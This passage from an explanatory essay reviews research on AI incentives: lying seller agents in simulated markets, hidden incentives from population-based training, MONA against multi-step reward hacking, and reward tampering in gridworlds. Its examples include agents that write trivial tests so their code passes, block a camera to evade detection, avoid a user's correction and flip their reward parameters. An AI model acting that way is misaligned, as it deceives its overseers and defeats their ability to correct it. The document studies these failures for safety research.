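Vague ones can. Suppose the adviser says only whether the truth is "low" or "high", with a boundary at c. On hearing "low", the listener chooses the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "high", they choose (1 + c)/2. An adviser who sees that the truth is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal choice, c + b, must be halfway between the listener's two responses:

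c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the listener chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". The adviser prefers 0.15 when the truth is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above 0.3, so it has no reason to send the wrong message.

With three or more messages, the same reasoning requires each range to be 4b longer than the one below it. If the bias is 0.1, the second and third of three ranges would be 0.4 and 0.8 longer than the first, and together they would be longer than the whole interval. The adviser can therefore use at most two informative messages. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the general condition that n messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b < 1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message carries any information and the listener ignores the adviser.

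The listener's choice is often wrong in a particular case, but it averages 0.5, the same as the truth, since 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5. The adviser's bias doesn't raise the average choice, and it hurts both the adviser and the listener. The squared distance between the listener's choice and the adviser's ideal averages 0.041, but it would average 0.010 if the adviser could commit to telling the exact truth.

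All this assumes that the listener knows the adviser's bias and how it chooses its messages, like an evaluator who knows an agent's policy. A listener who believed every report would choose a number about 0.1 too high each time. That listener would still be closer to the truth than the informed one, with an average squared error of about 0.010 instead of 0.031, because a constant exaggeration preserves the details that vague messages leave out.

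A speaker can keep deceiving an audience only while the audience remains wrong about the speaker. This can happen when the audience doesn't know what the speaker stands to gain, finds the speaker's claims too difficult or expensive to check, or sees too few outcomes to learn from them.

### What the simulated audiences could learn

El and Zou's characters were in all of these positions. They never saw the original documents, so they couldn't check a claim. They had no memory, so a customer misled by one pitch approached the next with the same trust. They were told that they were shopping, voting or scrolling through a feed, but not that the writer was learning from their choices. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

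The client in the bidding contest knew that the bidders were competing and could read their challenges to each other, but it never found out whether the winner delivered. It was instructed to judge from the transcript alone and to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so a false promise could count as much as a true one. About nine in ten bidders lied, and a client that knew this would give such promises little weight.

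Both experiments therefore show how agents behave towards an audience that can't learn from being misled. Some real audiences are in a similar position, such as people who buy a product once and can't test it, or who read a post and never see a correction. Replacing human buyers with AI ones may not help. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models choose between an honest product listing and the same listing with invented features added. The most sceptical model chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time when one feature was false, and the others chose it almost always.

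### Reputation

Buyers often discover the truth after they have paid, and can warn others. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. The buyers remembered earlier rounds and rated their purchases. Prices were fixed. A seller who advertised honestly earned $4 from a high-quality product and $1 from a low-quality one. Advertising a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

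Lying therefore earned the most in any single sale, but bad ratings could reduce later earnings. Suppose, for simplicity, that a seller makes one sale per round and loses all its customers once a bad rating appears. If ratings appear after one round, a lie earns an extra $2 now but costs at least $4 in every later round, so it is profitable only in the last round. If ratings take three rounds to appear, the seller can lie safely in each of the last three. Buyers who realised this would stop trusting high-quality claims in those rounds. The seller would then have no reputation to protect in the round before, so buyers would stop trusting its claims in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

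The simulated market didn't collapse like this, but about 13% of its sales were counterfeit, meaning low-quality goods sold as high-quality. Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans. All of them intended to exploit the final round, about 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before ratings appeared, and 63% considered returning under a new identity. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay that found similar behaviour in people, with negative feedback rising by 44% before sellers left the site.

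### Penalties

An immediate penalty can deter a seller who has no future sales to protect. In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a listing, which required an $8 deposit for a product advertised as high-quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. By the earlier break-even reasoning, lying under a warrant earns less than honestly selling a high-quality product once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

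With warrants, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Like the biased adviser, the sellers did better when buyers had a reason to believe them. These averages come from only five runs, and the results varied widely, especially without warrants.

Warrants worked less well when Lei and colleagues sent the sellers messages about a price war. The sellers then made 8.0 counterfeit sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without. Lei and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to pressure on profit margins. But the platform still set the prices, so the payoff from lying hadn't changed, and the sellers seem to have responded to the messages themselves.

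Warrants require someone to establish the truth after a sale. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see only complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round, a seller's reputation falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the seller's current reputation and τ is a rate the platform tolerates. The constant c sets the overall severity. The term with λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers are less likely to notice or report their lies. The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation they kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

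The tolerance also lets sellers lie a little. Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the platform tolerates 7.5%, and a share d of misled buyers complain. A seller can then mislead this share of its buyers without any penalty:

(7.5% − 5%) / (d − 5%)

If 30% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead a tenth of its customers without being penalised. If 10% complain, it can mislead half of them, and if 7.5% complain, it can mislead them all. The penalty works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than buyers who were treated honestly.

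Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the attributes that language models added to listings were false, despite instructions to be honest. A well-designed penalty, which reduced a seller's reputation and sales enough to make lying unprofitable, barely changed this by itself. The models cut back only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each fall in a seller's score, asking it to reconsider what might have lost it sales. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the seller's instructions for the rest of the run, the share of false attributes fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A generic reminder to reflect, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. The models didn't connect their lost sales with their false claims until they were prompted to look for a cause.

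## Training that rewards only the next step

An agent that polarises a user or blocks a sensor often gives up some reward at first and gains more later. Myopic training reinforces each action only by the reward of its own step, which would leave the agent no reason to make this sacrifice. It does not remove the incentive for actions that are rewarded within one step, such as showing clickbait. It is also harder to achieve than it looks, because other parts of the training process can respond to later rewards even when the agent's own learning rule ignores them.

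### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the data they will later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

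| The incentive is | Meaning | In the news example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would improve the system's score | Some readers are harder to predict than others |
| Hidden | The system would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Training never connects a recommendation with later changes in the audience |
| Revealed | With enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance | Some part of training compares recommenders after their audiences have changed |
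| Pursued | The system actually behaves this way | The recommender drives readers away |

A system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it lacks the ability or is unlucky, so good behaviour doesn't show that an incentive is hidden.

Developers routinely hide incentives. For example, an image-recognition program would score better if it memorised the test answers, so developers keep the test out of the training data. Hiding the incentive to change people's preferences does not reward a system for keeping those preferences fixed, so a recommender has no reason to resist when a reader changes their mind after hearing a good argument.

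### A game against a past self

Krueger and colleagues wanted tests so simple that any learner would pursue an incentive once training revealed it. They call these "unit tests", a programming term for small checks on individual parts of a program. In one, based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and the one before it.

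| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the discounted next reward by γ, so it earns more overall when γ is above 0.5. A myopic agent has a γ of 0, so it should defect.

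In this game, cooperation is the unwanted behaviour. It represents giving up reward now to make the world more rewarding later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did this when it showed left-wing users right-wing posts that few of them clicked on.

Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with a standard method that reinforces each action according to its immediate reward. These agents almost never learned to cooperate. Plain learners also passed a second test, which was to predict two random numbers that each average 0. Predicting above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict at the next step but increases the current error.

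### How later rewards get back in

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Every learner was still myopic, and the rewards were the same. But with large populations and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate, and learners in the prediction test often made the exaggerated predictions.

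Krueger and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the outer loop, the procedure that compares and copies the learners, operates over several steps. A learner that happens to cooperate throughout an interval finishes it with a higher reward than one that happens to defect, so the outer loop copies it. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

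Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between present and past actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, which raises its current reward. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 once, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. Soon both defectors are earning −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators.

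The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so the agent estimated only the average immediate reward of each action. Apart from occasional random choices, it chose the action with the higher estimate. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent tends to repeat its choices. It earns about −0.5 per step during a long run of defection and about 0 during a long run of cooperation, so its estimate for cooperating includes the benefits of earlier cooperation.

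In 3 of 5 runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. The same happened in 10 of the full set of 30 runs. The pattern persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But these failures required an artificial start, in which the agent had just cooperated and had a made-up memory of a defection that went badly. Without this start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that the problem can occur without an outer loop, but not that it is common.

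The result for population-based training matters more in practice, because developers often train several versions of a system and keep the best. A platform that tests several ranking algorithms and keeps the one with the most returning users is also running a kind of outer loop, even if each algorithm learns only from the next click. Selection among a handful of candidates would be weak, since agents in the experiment cooperated more when the population was large.

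### Context swapping and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperating therefore helps a rival, because the outer loop compares the two learners.

In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of the plain learners. Agents in populations of 10 still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop compared them after every step. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time.

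It didn't work on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top of the page, the type of reader who saw it became more interested in similar articles. Readers also visited more or less often depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and compared the results with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps.

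Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster, and readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the effect. Below 60%, they changed their readers less, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

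Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes, and it slowed learning when Krueger and colleagues used it without population-based training. They suggest that the method works poorly in this setting because the audiences in the different copies drift apart, so the best article for one is no longer the best for another. A real news service would probably have the same difficulty, since real audiences also differ.

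The researchers wrote the rules by which articles change readers, so plain recommenders also changed readers. The simulation shows only that an outer loop can increase the effect, and it did so only when readers started out fairly evenly divided among the types and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

### Letting an overseer look ahead

Myopic training also removes incentives that designers want. If an agent gets a reward only when its program works, myopic training gives it no reason to plan the program first. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method from Google DeepMind called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", intended to keep useful planning without rewarding the agent for later results. The agent is trained to maximise only the immediate reward for each step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step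 will be for the rest of the task.

For the first action of an episode, the two kinds of training maximise the expected value of:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The second action is trained on r₂ + A₂, and so on. The training signal for an action never includes the rewards that actually arrive later.

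The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return through two or more steps, none of which is enough by itself. The method prevents this as long as the strategy's first step looks no better to the overseer than honest work, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the strategy.

Their Theorem 3.1 uses the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to list what the agent could still gain by influencing.

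| Variable | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The state that the action immediately produces | Yes | Yes |
| The immediate reward | Yes | Yes |
| The overseer's approval of the action | Not part of the objective | Yes |
| All later states and rewards | Yes | No |

The proof follows from the arrows in the two diagrams. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path leads from the action through each later state to a later reward that the agent maximises:

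action → next state → later state → later reward

In MONA's diagram, the current action is not chosen to maximise later rewards, so the path through later states does not reach any reward that affects the choice. The theorem therefore implies that the agent has no incentive to prepare a future hack, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of the present action.

It also assumes that training is truly myopic. If developers trained many MONA agents and kept those with the highest total return, they would add an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. That loop might favour agents that had found a hack by chance.

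Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommender rewarded only for predicted clicks is a special case of their method.

### Programs that pass their own tests

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another language model scored for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The other model's score counted a tenth as much. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to improve much with training.

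Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. The table uses invented scores to show why this matters.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of its own tests that the program passes | 0.7 | 1 |
| Credit to the tests in ordinary training | 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 | 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 |
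| Credit to the tests in MONA | 0.09 | 0.08 |

After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program passed by returning the list unchanged. The model earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues repeated both kinds of training ten times.

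Scoring each step is therefore not enough to prevent the hack. The ordinary training also scored the tests, but it still added the later reward for the program.

It is less obvious why MONA didn't produce trivial tests, since the overseer was supposed to score only correctness and a trivial test can be correct. In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, says the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, though nobody had asked it to. If both kinds of test had scored equally, nothing in MONA would have favoured either, and the outcome would have depended on the initial tendencies of the model being trained. The team didn't run that experiment. Lindner thinks a slight preference for thorough tests is realistic, because a person would find ten identical tests odd even without knowing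 what they were for.

A second experiment, with loan applications, gave a similar result: ordinary training taught a language model a hidden two-step strategy, and MONA did not.

Agents don't always learn the hack under ordinary training. In an auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried this during training and received higher rewards, but went back to competing. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but the agents did not end up pursuing it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

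### Blocking the camera

The third main experiment used a small grid, usually four by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

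Suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and the hack takes 16. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, while the hack earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. An agent that maximises the whole return will block the camera.

To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that pushes in a single box by the best route. They then scored each position by how well this trusted policy would do from there. The trusted policy never collects a second box, so a move that blocks the camera gains no approval.

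One experiment varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions, beginning with those from which the hack took the fewest moves. When the camera took more boxes to block, the agent could safely look further ahead. In practice, designers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack took, so they would have to guess cautiously.

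Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, an agent that optimised only one step often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed. Some horizons were still long enough for the task but too short for the hack, and Lindner gives about 5 to 15 steps as an example. Systematic errors are probably worse than random ones, because an overseer whose mistakes all favour the same kind of bad plan could teach the agent that plan. Lindner calls it an open question whether real overseers make such mistakes.

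Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA prevents hacks only by making the agent less likely to try them. They started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent stopped doing this and learned to push in a single box. This supports their claim that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards.

### Deceiving the overseer

MONA does not remove the incentive for deception that is rewarded within a single step. Lindner describes RLHF as almost a form of MONA already, since developers usually train a chatbot on ratings of individual replies. The flattery that GPT-4o's users saw would fit within a single reply, so short-sighted training would not have removed the reward for it. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each of its tests. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty for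 long programs.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect because an agent has fewer ways to mislead its judge in a shorter piece of work. This depends on how long a step is. Lindner suggests that developers could stop a research agent after an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. If the agent can do serious damage or mislead its overseer within that hour, the step is too long. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with better ways to judge individual steps.

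An overseer's foresight can also bring the long-term incentive back. Filan raises with Lindner an objection that AI researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and its overseer judges each paragraph by imagining how the finished book will turn out. If the overseer expects a bestseller but doesn't notice that it will be propaganda, they will approve the opening paragraphs. The system then gets a reward for starting a long-term plan that the overseer would reject if they understood it.

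Lindner accepts that such a plan could be optimal under MONA, but doubts that training would find it. An overseer who sees no advantage in the first step won't reward it, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. The danger arises when an overseer correctly predicts success without seeing how the agent will achieve it. Lindner expects this to be rare. Filan suggests that it could happen whenever an agent delegates, for instance by setting up a company. The overseer may correctly expect the company to make money without foreseeing that it will do so dishonestly.

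### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the approval, from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides whether to approve | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may be fooled about the step |
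| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulation |
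| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

One experiment tested something close to the fourth method. A frozen model, which training could not change, finished the task after the agent's step, and the result determined the approval for that step. The agent was optimised for only one step, but it quickly learned to word its work so that the frozen model completed the hack.

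This conflicts with one of the remedies for one-step deception. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants became more honest when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ratings based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking, and they expect forecasts to be safer for future superhuman systems. Which danger is greater probably depends on how much the agent can affect the outcome it is judged on. An agent that writes its own tests can change what counts as success, while the shopping assistant couldn't change whether a television had an 8K screen.

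### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA rules out bad plans that people don't understand, but it also rules out good ones. Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a mistake to experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because an overseer who couldn't see its value wouldn't approve of it.

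An agent trained this way can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the return that an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. The agent can always copy the expert's next action, so it does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better whenever it finds an action with higher approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an agent that optimises perfectly. But success in the proof means earning the given reward, so if that reward favours a hack and the "expert" uses it, MONA will teach the agent the hack.

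People can also recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner says he often reads excellent research proposals that he would never have come up with. Filan says that when Go players saw Move 37, they took it seriously, even if they couldn't tell that it was best. He suggests training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would help measure how much performance is lost by rewarding only the next step, which so far has been judged mainly by argument.

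A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths, the first with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second with −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step or all three takes the first path, which has the higher total, but an agent that counts two steps takes the second. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could begin a multi-step hack by accident because the first step had a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less likely than finding a hack by optimising for it, but they couldn't prove a general guarantee.

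They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in the systems of 2025, so they advised improving monitoring first and did not recommend MONA for those systems. They thought MONA would become more valuable for agents whose hacks people could no longer detect.

### Later tests and longer tasks

The language-model experiments had only two steps, and Lindner told Filan that he most wanted a realistic demonstration. Heath's (2026) follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the small grid instead. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, made of two simple programs that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares the best of these runs with results that Farquhar and colleagues had released for agents controlled by a neural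 network.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from the trusted policy | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. Heath notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Each run also had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath did most of them only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a hack, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

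In both MONA's theorem and its experiments, the agent still has an incentive to deceive the overseer within a single step. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore describes MONA too broadly when it lists it as a way to address deception by AI agents.

Meanwhile, developers have been training models for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work that failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, then built new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Its summary doesn't attribute the failures to reward hacking. OpenAI's response was closer to the monitoring that Farquhar and colleagues recommended for current systems than to training that rewards only the next step.

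## Agents that can alter their own reward function

The agent that blocked the camera did not change its scoring rule. Some agents could earn more reward by changing theirs, either because the rule runs on a computer they can reach or because a user updates it while they work. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show this incentive in a small gridworld and propose designs that would remove it.

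### Rocks and diamonds

The agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want it to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either 1 or −1. The designers want 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the two values start out swapped. A user stands beside the agent and corrects both parameters if the agent steps on the user's square. Each parameter also has its own square, and the agent reverses the parameter's sign by stepping there. The designers hope the agent will visit the user and stay off the parameter squares.

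The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose an episode lasts 40 steps and the goal area has room for all three objects. The delivery times in the table are invented. An object that arrives at step 10 counts in each of the remaining 30 steps.

| Route | Deliveries | Reward received | Value by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, gather the diamond | Diamond at step 10 | 30 | 30 |
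| Walk around the user, gather rocks | Rocks at steps 12 and 20 | 28 + 20 = 48 | −48 |
| Walk around the user, reverse the diamond parameter, gather everything | Diamond at step 16, rocks at steps 22 and 30 | 24 + 18 + 10 = 52 | −4 |

An ordinary reward maximiser reverses the parameter and gathers everything, as the optimal agent does in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld. Its incentive to do this also depends on the length of the episode. Over 20 steps, visiting the user earns a reward of 10, gathering rocks earns 8 and reversing the parameter earns 4, so the agent has no reason to tamper.

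### Function, feedback and inputs

An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward, the feedback people use to train or correct that program, or the information the program receives about the world.

| Target | Example | Does it involve manipulating a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | An agent uses a bug in some versions of Super Mario to run its own code and set its score | No, unless it needs someone's help to reach the program |
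| Feedback | An assistant changes its user's tastes so that they give higher ratings | Often, because the feedback usually comes from people |
| Inputs | A self-driving car exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived | Only if the input is a person's report or judgement |

The Super Mario bug is real, but the agents in these examples are hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a form of function tampering because both change the reward function the agent ends up with.

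The assistant, which comes from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), has the same incentive as the system that converted Bob. The agent in the gridworld tampers with feedback more simply, by walking around the user. This prevents a correction without changing what the user believes or wants. The car is a borderline case. Its owner may see and believe the false position, but if the reward depends only on the GPS reading, the owner's mistake is a side effect that doesn't increase the car's reward.

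### Judging plans by the present function

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent judge every future state by the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state at step t and θ_t the parameters at that step. When choosing an action at step k, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected value of:

ordinary agent: the sum of R(S_t; θ_t) over all later steps

current-reward-function agent: the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) over all later steps

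The agent cannot gain by changing its future reward function to give higher rewards, because that function is no longer part of the sum it maximises. In the example, the present function gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Under this function, reversing the parameter and gathering everything is worth −24 + 18 + 10 = 4, while gathering only rocks is worth 48.

Whether the agent will avoid the user depends on whether it foresees how a correction would change its later choices. Suppose that walking through the user's square saves two steps, so the rocks could arrive at steps 10 and 18. At the start, the two versions of the agent value the routes as follows.

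| Route | Agent that foresees the change | Agent that ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Through the user's square | −30 | 30 + 22 = 52 |
| Around the user | 48 | 48 |

The agent that foresees the correction predicts that it would then gather the diamond, which is worth −30 under its current reward function. It therefore avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, as Omohundro expected of systems that protect their goals. The other agent plans as if it would keep gathering rocks even if its parameters changed. It takes the shorter path, the user corrects it on the way, and it then gathers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues describe the same two outcomes in their gridworld.

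The agent that ignores the change is indifferent to correction, so it doesn't seek it. If the user stood a few steps off the path, this agent would walk past them and collect rocks.

Everitt and colleagues need two assumptions to show indifference. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people or programs can inspect the function, since the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not the agent's future parameters. The result for the agent that foresees changes also requires that the function carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter its function to learn something from the user's reaction.

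An agent that preserves its reward function protects it from accidental changes, while an indifferent agent lets the user change it, so neither is better for every purpose. Designers may also end up with one or the other without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may ignore changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take these changes into account.

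### Rewards the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. An agent could instead treat the right reward function as an unknown fact and try to discover it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* examines when this works, using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child can earn a reward of 10 if that is the goal, but only 1 if the goal is to become a doctor.

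If both parents would give the same answer, the child can only find out what it is. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls this second process "riggable". Since the child would get 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor, it would ask the mother even if it lost 1 point under either goal by doing so, because it would still get 9 points instead of 1.

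A learning process is uninfluenceable if, for every reward function R and every history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = the sum, over every possible environment μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can change how much it knows about its environment, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment.

A weaker condition, "unriggable", requires only that no policy changes the expected reward function. An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is still one half, so the expected reward function is unchanged, but the program now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

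The paper also reports a test in a grid containing a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary learning agent never asked them. Without an answer, its reward was an even mixture of the two goals, so it took the money and earned 4.9 by its own reward function but −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

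One way to remove the incentive to tamper is to give the agent a counterfactual reward. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the message itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise the reward that person would have written had it never been switched on, because nothing it writes changes what would have happened. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, designers could specify a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would have set the function to reward diamonds if it had followed that policy, so it gathers diamonds.

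This method assumes that the agent can predict what people would have done and that the designers have chosen a safe policy for the comparison. It can also lead the agent to ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. The alternative is for the agent to infer the intended reward function directly from what the user says and does. Designers must then specify how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants, and the agent can't check this from its own data. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with an incentive to learn what its user wants might interrogate the user forcefully.

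According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a reward-learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to prevent rigging have to get a great deal right in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise where the agent learns its reward through a process it cannot influence, but is indifferent to changes in that process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process without the agent resisting.

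### False inputs

Even a correct and protected reward function can give high rewards when it receives false information. In a second gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. An ordinary agent's best policy is to cover its whole view with these pictures and walk to the goal area, where the reward function counts them as diamonds.

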